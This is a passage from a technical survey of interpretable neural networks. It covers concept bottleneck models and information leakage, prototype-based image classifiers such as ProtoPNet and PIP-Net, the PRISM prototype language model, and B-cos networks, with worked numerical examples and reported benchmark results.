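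Still, the bottleneck made the networks less dependent on backgrounds. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scene during training, then reshuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds, and the background predicts it poorly.

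### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues imitated an expert correcting the model's mistakes by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts on a knee X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected, since its second half had been trained on true values. A joint model with λ at 0.01 became slightly worse when its concepts were corrected.

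On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all those about wing colour. In the sequential and joint models, f receives logits instead of yes-or-no answers, and no logit naturally stands for "yes" or "no". They therefore used a value near the top of the range seen in training for "yes", and one near the bottom for "no". This is a practical case of the validity condition from the goldfinch network.

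The corrections came from a program that never makes mistakes, not from a radiologist. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tests a simulated expert that does make errors. A bird classifier with yes-or-no concepts averaged 96.0% accuracy over the course of corrections when every answer was right, 92.9% when one in ten was wrong, and 83.0% when one in five was wrong.

Correcting a concept shows how the model's prediction would change, but the real outcome wouldn't necessarily change in the same way. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, a model can still use swelling as a concept, and changing its value will change the predicted grade. The step from pixels to concepts is opaque, as in the goldfinch network. In the knee model, the step from concepts to grade was also a neural network, though a small one, so a reader couldn't follow the arithmetic. A weighted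 sum was about as accurate before corrections but improved less with them, and Koh and colleagues did not know why.

### How a "yes" can carry the answer

Suppose a jointly trained model has to tell cats from dogs using one concept, "has fur". It gives every cat a score of 0.58 and every dog a score of 0.51. Both scores mean "yes", and both are correct. But f receives the numbers, and it can compute the probability of a cat as

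$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(\text{score}-0.545)}}$$

which is 0.97 for the cats and 0.03 for the dogs. The concept variable now carries the answer, although fur can't distinguish the two animals. This is leakage.

Joint training encourages leakage. A network that gave every animal 0.58 could only guess the species, so its cross-entropy would be 0.69, while the leaking network's is 0.03. The leaking network's concept loss is slightly higher, 0.61 instead of 0.54, because 0.51 is a less confident "yes" than 0.58. The total loss is therefore lower with leakage unless λ is above about 10. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the flaw to the loss itself, which makes each variable predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information.

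Leakage also makes corrections harmful. If a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets the score to 1, the formula above returns "cat" with near certainty. The model still meets the nativeness condition but fails the interpretation condition.

### Testing for leakage

One test is to remove most of the concepts and see whether accuracy falls. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a knee model with each of the ten concepts alone and compared it with a predictor given that concept's true value. The table gives the error in the knee grade.

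| Model | One concept (average of ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model was almost as accurate as with ten, and far more accurate than it could have been using only the true value of that concept. Most of the information it used must therefore have passed through the concept variable without being part of the concept. The last column also shows that corrections help so much because the grade is usually right when the concepts are right.

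The sequential models had a lower error than the predictor with true values on nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, though Margeloiu and colleagues consider the two similar. Some of this difference may be harmless. If radiologists record joint narrowing in whole numbers, a predicted 1.4 can describe the narrowing more precisely than their 1.

They also made heat maps of the pixels that affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs, even with independent training. The researchers acknowledge that heat maps can be wrong, but labels assigned by species would lead to this result, because the whole bird is a better guide to the species than the legs are.

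Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the right answer was always "no". Then they froze that network and used its two scores to train a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values would give 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69% using the scores.

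The first network had never seen the odd-or-even labels. But a 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score for "is a 4" carries some information about which digit it is. Hinton's student network used the same kind of information to learn to recognise 3s without having seen any. That information helps distillation, but it makes the concept names less reliable because the scores encode more than the names describe.

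Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a needed concept is missing. They made artificial data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of the concepts are "yes". Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be sure of the label when those two agree but has to guess when they differ, which gives an AUC of 0.875. A joint model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two variables also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

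Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't learn that concept reliably and sometimes picked up information about the other two. Removing correlations between the concept variables also failed, since two variables can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

### Yes-or-no concepts

The obvious remedy is to round each score, or draw a "yes" or "no" according to its probability, before passing it to f. The difference between 0.58 and 0.51 then can't carry extra information about the label. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a standard model classified well on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. With yes-or-no concepts, its accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

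Forcing predictions through named concepts usually lowers accuracy. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) attribute part of the loss to models that predict each concept separately, and so can predict that an animal has both fur and scales. Their network predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted, so that predicting "fur" makes "scales" less likely. The table gives their results on the birds, in percent.

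| Model | Right species | All 112 concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Scores, sequential | 73.9 | 46.1 |
| Scores, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Scores, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes or no, predicted separately | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Yes or no, predicted in turn | 81.7 | 81.4 |

In the fourth row, with the λ that Koh and colleagues had chosen, the model named the right species for 82% of the birds but got the full list of concepts right for only one bird in a thousand. The model in the last row comes within a percentage point of the best accuracy and produces far better lists. This may be partly because the second half of the yes-or-no models had a hidden layer, which made it more powerful than the plain weighted sum used in the others.

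Predicting concepts in a fixed order makes corrections awkward, because a corrected concept should also affect the ones before it. Park's model handles this with a set of hidden profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. The network gives each profile k a probability π<sub>k</sub> for the image, and each concept j a probability p<sub>kj</sub> within that profile. When a person confirms that concept s is present, the probabilities become

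$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k\, p_{ks}}{\sum_l \pi_l\, p_{ls}}, \qquad P(c_j = 1) = \sum_k \pi_k'\, p_{kj}$$

Suppose a bird is equally likely to fit a dark profile or a pale one, and a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the dark profile and 0.1 in the pale one. The probability of a black throat starts at 0.5. Once a person confirms the black crown, the dark profile's probability rises to 0.9 and the black throat's to 0.82. In Park's tests on the birds, five corrections raised accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, compared with a rise from 67.3% to 76.8% for a yes-or-no model that treats concepts separately.

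Yes-or-no concepts can still leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the answers to even a modest number of random yes-or-no questions about a digit image, meaningless to people, captured a surprising amount of information about it. A long list of answers can identify an image whatever the questions were, so a model with hundreds of concepts may predict well even if its concepts are misnamed.

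### Side channels and concept embeddings

If the concepts leave out something that matters, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no variables that the network can use for information the named concepts lack. Steerling-8B includes unknown concepts alongside its named ones for a similar reason.

Where every prediction has to rest on named concepts, the side channel can be left out. A small extra network then guesses the unnamed variables from the named ones, so f still gets the inputs it expects but learns nothing more about the image. Havasi and colleagues also use the side channel to estimate how complete the named concepts are:

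$$C = \frac{I(y;\,c)}{I(y;\,c,x)}$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In Mahinpei's artificial data, the label carries one bit of information. The two known concepts determine the label in half the cases and give no information about it in the rest, so they supply half a bit, and C is about 0.5. A user would then know that the named concepts account for only half of the information the model can extract about the label.

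Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel would interfere with corrections, because it might carry information about the concept being corrected. Havasi and colleagues found little sign of this. Models trained with a side channel and only some of the concepts responded to corrections about as well as models trained with all of them, except for the first one or two corrections on the bird data. But models that combine a side channel with concepts predicted in turn are slow to train. On hospital records, training took about two and a half hours, compared with eight minutes for a standard model.

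Concept embeddings go the other way and give each concept more room. For every concept, the network computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

$$\mathbf{e}_j = p_j\,\mathbf{e}_j^{+} + (1-p_j)\,\mathbf{e}_j^{-}$$

In Park's comparison, this raised accuracy on the birds from 67.3% to 69.6%. But average accuracy over the course of corrections was 87.5%, well below the 96.0% for yes-or-no concepts. Setting p to 1 selects the "present" vector, but the network computes that vector from the image, and its 16 numbers can encode much more than whether the concept is present. Park trained these models without practice corrections, and including them might have helped.

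### When nobody has labelled the concepts

Annotating 112 concepts for thousands of photographs takes a lot of work. Label-free models avoid this by using a language model to list relevant concepts and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each concept fits each picture. A sparse weighted sum of these scores gives the answer.

The names are then only as good as CLIP's judgement, which can be poor. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) checked CLIP against human annotations of 312 attributes in the bird photographs. CLIP's AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance, while a simple predictor trained on the annotations reached 0.86 to 0.88.

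Corrections can even make label-free models worse. On small photographs in ten classes, Park's label-free model fell from 86.7% to 77.8% accuracy after 50 corrections, while a yes-or-no model rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free model. Its concept scores have no fixed value for "yes", so someone has to choose the replacements, and the "true" values here also came from CLIP.

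Panousis and Marcos argue that researchers have paid too much attention to accuracy and to the number of concepts, and too little to whether the concepts are correct. Their Clarity score combines three quantities: the accuracy A, the sparsity S, which is the share of concepts inactive for an image, and the precision P, which is the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present. It is their harmonic mean:

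$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{A} + \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of the three is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. Two of their bird models show the trade-off:

| Source of concept scores | Right species | Active concepts per image | Of these, correct | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.2% | about 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Predictor trained on annotations | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

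The more accurate model lists about 51 properties, of which roughly eight are right. In both models, a separate part chooses which concepts to switch on for each image. It learns only from the species labels, so its choice of concepts can become a code for the species, much as the choice between 0.51 and 0.58 did. A label-free model that used the same 312 attributes reached 70.1% accuracy with a precision of 17%. It was designed for larger, machine-written lists of concepts, so it might do better with those.

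The usual measure of concept quality does not reveal this problem. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model that predicts "absent" for nearly every attribute is usually right. One CLIP-based model scored 88% by this measure, although only 18% of its active concepts were correct.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from lists of active concepts whether the model had classified the picture correctly. People's average confidence in a model correlated with its Clarity score at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was −0.47, though that could be due to chance, since the reported significance levels imply that only eight models were compared. The study measured how much people trusted the models, but it would be more useful to know whether better concepts helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

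### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Another way to do without labels is to let a program find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a frozen network and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small opaque classifier trained on the same internal values acts as the teacher. The student is a weighted sum of features that starts with almost none and gains one each round.

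In each round, the program fits the student's current features to the teacher's outputs and records what is left over in a table R. It looks up the examples with the largest errors and finds the parts of the image that matter to the teacher but not yet to the student. Features that are active in those parts become candidates. If c<sub>j</sub> lists how active feature j is on every example, its score is

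$$s_j = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^{\top} R\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j\rVert}$$

and the feature that best matches the leftover error joins the list. On a set of ten easy classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

The final training step repeatedly cuts the list off at a random length, so the student learns to classify pictures from only the first few concepts. When it classifies a new picture, it can stop as soon as it is confident. It needed two concepts to be over 90% confident about one picture of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

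Across six image datasets, the students' accuracy was within about two percentage points of their teachers' or higher. On five of the six, they used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a weighted sum over all the features. On three of the datasets, at most 27 concepts were enough to reach 90% of the student's full accuracy. The skin lesion dataset needed 135, and its teacher was also weak.

The method also works on text. A classifier for news articles reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts, matching a weighted sum of 31,477 features. On sentences from medical abstracts, accuracy was 76.0% with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% with 25,893 features. When the teacher was weaker, a language model not trained for the task, the students reached only 70.5% on the news articles and 43.8% on the medical sentences.

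Shorter lists are easier to check, but the concepts' names also need checking. For the text concepts, one language model wrote a description of each concept, and another used the description to predict how active the concept would be on new texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for the news and 0.53 for the medical abstracts, so the descriptions capture only part of what activates the concepts.

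The program also chooses concepts by how well they agree with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, "water" will probably be on the list. Stammer and colleagues expect people to notice such shortcuts more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands, but they haven't yet tested this. They also argue that leakage is limited because each concept is a single number, but Mahinpei's scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" were also single numbers, and they leaked. The method allows yes-or-no concepts, which would reduce the risk, but it then usually needs more of them for the same accuracy.

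## Classifying images by comparison with training examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Birdwatchers often identify a bird in a similar way, because its head looks like one they have seen before, even if they can't name what makes the two alike. To justify a label, ProtoPNet displays part of the new image beside the part of a training image that it matched. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it needs no concept labels. It is one of the image classifiers that Rudin helped develop.

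### From patches to a score

The first layers come from an ordinary image classifier and turn a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell holds between 128 and 512 numbers that describe the photograph around that position. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, so the network can compute the prototype's distance from every cell. Each class has ten prototypes of its own, so a network that classifies 200 bird species has 2,000.

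If z is a cell and p is a prototype, their similarity is

$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is high when the two lists nearly coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. It then multiplies that similarity by a separate weight for each class and adds up the products to get the logits.

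Suppose a network has just three prototypes: the wing of a goldfinch, the head of a goldfinch and the head of a yellow warbler. In a new photograph, the smallest squared distances to them are 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With ε at 0.0001, the similarities are 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class, and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class:

| Prototype | Similarity | Added to "goldfinch" | Added to "yellow warbler" |
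|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch wing | 4.6 | 4.6 | −2.3 |
| Goldfinch head | 2.4 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Warbler head | 0.7 | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| Logit | | 6.65 | −2.8 |

As with the toy goldfinch network, the table gives the exact effect of editing a similarity, but a reader needs the whole table. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) uses two species of penguin to show that the strongest match doesn't always determine the label. For example, if a photograph matches a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8 and three parts of an emperor penguin with a similarity of 3 each, and all the weights are 1, "emperor" wins by 9 to 8. An explanation that showed only the beak would point to the wrong species.

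### Three stages of training

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the prototypes and the layers before them, while the last layer's weights stay at 1 and −0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy plus λ<sub>1</sub> times a clustering loss and λ<sub>2</sub> times a separation loss:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p \,\in\, P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z \,\in\, x_i} \lVert z-p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p \,\notin\, P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z \,\in\, x_i} \lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

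Here P<sub>y<sub>i</sub></sub> is the set of prototypes for the correct class of image i, and z runs over the image's cells. The clustering loss is low if every image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss is low if every image's cells are all far from the prototypes of other classes. The separation loss discourages a goldfinch prototype from representing a feature that warblers share, such as a yellow breast.

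A prototype found this way is only a list of numbers and may not correspond to any picture. In the second stage, the program therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class. It then illustrates the prototype by cutting out the rectangle of that image that is most similar to it.

Moving the prototypes can change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the winning logit is far enough ahead. With m prototypes per class, the required lead is

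$$2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where δ is between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes per class, this comes to at least 13.9, or odds of about a million to one over the runner-up, so the theorem protects only very confident predictions. It also assumes that prototypes have no effect on other classes' logits.

The third stage retrains only the last layer, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to. Most of these weights shrink from −0.5 to nearly zero. In the example above, the logits become 7.0 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues used the penalty to avoid explanations like "this is a warbler because it doesn't look like a goldfinch".

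### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. They tested the networks on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues later used for concept bottlenecks, cropping each photograph to the bird. ProtoPNet was less accurate in four cases, by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and more accurate in the other two, by 1.5 and 2.9 points. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. On photographs of 196 car models, accuracy with and without prototypes differed by at most 3 points.

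Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on birds and 91.4% on cars. The combined model is still a sum of similarities, but a reader has three times as many prototypes to examine. Chen and colleagues compare it with other published networks, which reached up to 86.5% on birds and 92.8% on cars. This comparison favors ProtoPNet, since combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs of birds, the single models reached only 72.7% to 75.7%, and the combined model reached 80.8%.

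### What looks alike to a network

A comparison explains a decision only if a person would find the two patches alike for the same reasons as the model. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) looked for cases where ProtoPNet's similarity scores would not match people's judgments.

They first added noise, too faint for people to notice, to bird photographs that the network had classified correctly. They computed the noise to move a prototype's best match to another part of the picture. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had received before. The network still named the species correctly, so a user could not have detected the mismatch from its answer.

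Hoffmann and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it moved any one of a photograph's five best-matching prototypes. By this lenient standard, they succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

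Few people would tamper with bird photographs like this, but image compression is common. In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. People can barely see the difference. One network classified 80.2% of test pictures correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. Without compression, similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes scored highest.

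The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression to distinguish the two groups of species. Its explanations were accurate in one sense, because the similarities did produce the answer. But a person who saw two heads side by side would have assumed they matched because of colour or shape.

Retraining mostly fixed this problem. When each training picture had a 50% chance of being compressed, the same network scored 74.7% on the partly compressed test pictures and 76.3% on the originals, and its similarities changed much less between the two. But this approach, like Ross and colleagues' masks, requires someone to suspect the false cue first.

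ProtoPNet measures closeness between lists of numbers produced by an opaque network, and nothing in its loss makes that closeness match similarity as people see it. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution, but they don't dispute that prototypes are often useful. They worry most about medical images, where a doctor may not notice that a match makes no sense.

Even the position of a match can mislead, because the rectangle on the screen covers a small part of the picture, while the numbers in a grid cell usually depend on a much larger area. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on networks of this kind and lists such misalignment among the open problems, along with duplicate prototypes, prototypes of the background, and prototypes that change from one training run to the next. It also cites HIVE, a study with human participants that measured the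 disagreement over similarity directly.

### Teaching the network what counts as the same

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) trace part of the problem to the clustering loss. Suppose one class consists of pictures that contain either a sun or a dog. The loss pulls all these pictures towards that class's prototypes, so a single prototype can come to represent both the sun and the dog. The network then treats the two as similar because they belong to the same class.

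PIP-Net learns its prototypes mainly from pairs of pictures. The program alters a training image in two different ways that a person would consider unimportant, and it trains the network to assign each patch to the same prototype in both versions. For every patch, the network gives a probability to each prototype, and the probabilities add up to one. If z′ and z″ are the probabilities for the two versions of a patch, the loss is

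$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

where H and W are the height and width of the grid. With two prototypes, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a loss of 0.30 for that patch, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 1.71. Two identical but undecided answers of (0.5, 0.5) still give 0.69, so the loss also favours clear assignments. The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch.

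After this preparation, the program adds the classification loss and trains the whole network. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the prototypes found in the picture, with weights that can't be negative and are mostly zero. The table compares PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and two intermediate designs. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool shares them between classes. Purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same part of a bird.

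| Model | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Prototypes, birds | Used per bird picture | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 88.9% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet) | 82.0% | 86.5% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3% | 88.2% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

The rise in purity from 0.46 to 0.93 overstates the effect of the new training method. The earlier models used ResNet, an older image network, and PIP-Net reached only 0.65 with ResNet. The rest of the gain came from switching to ConvNeXt. Purity also can't show why the model matches patches. Ten patches could all contain a wing, but the model could be matching them by the sky behind it.

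PIP-Net can also decline to answer, because its scores stay near zero when it finds no relevant prototype. A model trained on pictures of cats and dogs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of such pictures, accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. But on more varied photographs, covering 158 classes of animals and objects, PIP-Net was less accurate than an ordinary ConvNeXt, at 85% compared with 91%.

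A readable prototype can reveal a false cue. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin images in which one prototype was a coloured patch, the same false cue that Heo, Piratla and colleagues used in their tests. Setting that prototype's weight to zero would remove it from the score.

More recent work suggests that prototypes can still lack a clear meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that people often find PIP-Net's prototypes unclear, and proposes adapting them to the individual user. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, by Zhu, Fan and colleagues, finds that prototypes still tend to repeat one another. *OPAL* (2026) instead simplifies training by replacing the separate stages with one.

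*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures whether matched images look alike, using two formulas that approximate human judgements of similarity. Across five datasets, its matches scored 17% better on average than those of the best earlier method. The paper acknowledges that human judges would have been the ideal test.

### Tracing a language model's words to its training data

Prototypes can also link a language model's output to the text it learned from. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a matrix W turns it into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present PRISM, which rewrites the hidden state as a mixture of prototypes. Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, took part in the work.

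PRISM compares the hidden state z with every prototype, discards negative similarities and keeps the largest few, for example 32 out of 16,384. These similarities a<sub>i</sub> become the amounts in the mixture. Whatever the mixture misses goes into a residual r, so the logits are exactly

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\, Wp_i$$

Each prototype p<sub>i</sub> always favours the same tokens, those with high values in Wp<sub>i</sub>. In a small model trained on children's stories, the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little" activated 16 prototypes. One favoured "bit", another "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "care".

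ProtoPNet's own last layer would be too large here, because it has a separate weight for every pair of prototype and class. With 16,384 prototypes and roughly 50,000 tokens, it would need about 800 million weights. PRISM reuses W and adds only 26 million weights.

Besides the cross-entropy, the training loss includes a penalty on the size of the residual and two clustering terms. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest hidden state, and the other pulls each hidden state towards the nearest prototype. Ley and colleagues left out the replacement step because a passage could usually continue with any of several words, while the training text contains only one. A PRISM prototype is therefore the centre of a group of similar training passages, rather than any one of them.

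In the children's stories model, clustering changed the prototypes substantially but barely affected prediction. The average similarity between a prototype and its nearest hidden state rose from 0.18 to 0.99, while the cross-entropy rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the leading prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

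Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to a finished model. The similarity then reached at most 0.47, with about the same cross-entropy. At least in this small model, training the prototypes from the start produced a structure that adding them later did not.

Larger models gave mixed results. With 1.6 billion parameters and training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven standard tests, and an ordinary model averaged 48.89%. After training on a different mix of text, PRISM scored 47.3% and the ordinary model scored 49.7%. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to catch up.

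People can also use the prototypes to control the output. Ley and colleagues flagged 86 prototypes linked to sexual content and subtracted five times their contribution from the logits. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model's average rating of sexual content in the output fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with no loss of text quality. Subtracting a contribution once would remove it, so subtracting it five times reverses it at four times its original size, although activations were never negative in training. Under Madsen and colleagues' validity condition, the experiment shows that the prototypes are useful for control but gives little evidence about whether the original explanation was right.

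To find the training passages behind an output, PRISM estimates how training on position s affected the prediction at position q:

$$S(s \to q) = \big\langle \nabla_P L_q,\; H^{-1}\,\nabla_P L_s \big\rangle$$

The two gradients measure how the loss at each position would change if the prototypes P moved, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A high score means learning from s probably improved the prediction at q. Existing methods make a similar calculation for all of a model's weights, which is slow and requires rough approximations of H. PRISM needs only the few prototypes active at each training position, so the program can store them in advance.

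On a model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a leading method. Without the stored records, it was only twice as fast. The quick version kept about 80% of the passages that the full prototype calculation had ranked in the top 5%. Its rankings overlapped considerably with those of EK-FAC, but EK-FAC is itself an approximation. A more direct test would be to remove the highest-ranked passages, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Ley and colleagues leave further retraining studies to future work.

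PRISM's prototypes are also only at the output. One of them makes years such as 1941 and 1945 more likely outputs. A reader can look up the passages near it, which are about the Second World War, but can't find out why the rest of the network activated it.

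## Networks whose output is an exact weighted sum of the input

PRISM expresses only the last step of a language model as an exact sum. A B-cos network extends such a sum back through every layer, so a reader can see how much each pixel raised or lowered a class's logit. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) does this by replacing the basic unit of an image classifier.

### The unit

An ordinary unit usually adds a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. The weighted sum equals the length of the input (as a list of numbers), times the length of the weights, times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the input has exactly the same pattern as the weights, and 0 when the two are at right angles. A B-cos unit has no bias, scales its weights to length 1, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

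$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^{\top} x \,\cdot\, |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

For an input of length 2 and B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 gives a linear response of 1, which the extra factor halves to 0.5. If the cosine is 1, the unit gives 2. An ordinary unit with weights of length 1 would give 1 and 2, so the extra factor reduces the output for a poor match. It also makes the unit non-linear, so the network doesn't need a separate non-linear function between layers.

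### One matrix for the whole network

For any particular input, the cosine is just a number. Multiplying the weights by it turns the unit into a plain weighted sum, so a whole layer becomes a matrix. The matrices of successive layers multiply together into one:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots \tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

Here a<sub>j</sub> is the input to layer j. Each class has its own row in W(x). Multiplying each entry of that row by the matching input value gives that value's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class's logit.

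Suppose a tiny network receives the inputs 3 and 4. Its first layer has two units, A and B, and its second layer has one unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8. With B = 2, the sums come out as follows:

| Unit | Original weights | Weight on the input 3 | Weight on the input 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Final unit | 0.6 and 0.8, on A and B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 4.86 |

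Unit A's weights have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so they shrink to 0.6 and 0. Unit B's weights point in the same direction as the input, so they don't change. In the last row, the inputs contribute 2.41 and 2.45, which sum to the output.

Biases would make the weighted sum inexact, because they add something to the output that belongs to no pixel. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some small networks that kept biases, they accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. The paper also extends the method to vision transformers, where the pixels' contributions no longer add up to the full logit, because part of it comes from a learned code for each patch's position that is added to the input.

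Each pixel has six values instead of three: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these. With only the usual three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could not contribute to the weighted sum. The six values also let a row of W(x) be displayed as a colour picture, which often looks like the object.

### Why the weights come to match the input

A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when the cosine is 1, whereas an ordinary unit can raise its output by having larger weights. Böhle and his co-authors train the network with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a high logit for the right one. The easiest way to raise that logit is to align the weights with patterns that pictures of the class share. A higher B strengthens the pressure to align them but lowers accuracy, which fell from 93.8% with B at 1.25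 to 92.4% with B at 2.5 on small photographs in ten classes.

The loss can also produce maps that are exact but useless to a reader. With 1,000 classes, the loss is low only when the logits for the 999 wrong classes are strongly negative. Some networks achieved this by using the edges of the picture to add a large positive amount to every class's logit, then using the object to subtract from the wrong classes. Their maps correctly showed this, so they highlighted the edges of every picture. Böhle and colleagues changed the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/1,000, which a network can reach with a logit of zero. The maps then focused on the object.

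### Accuracy, and finding the right picture

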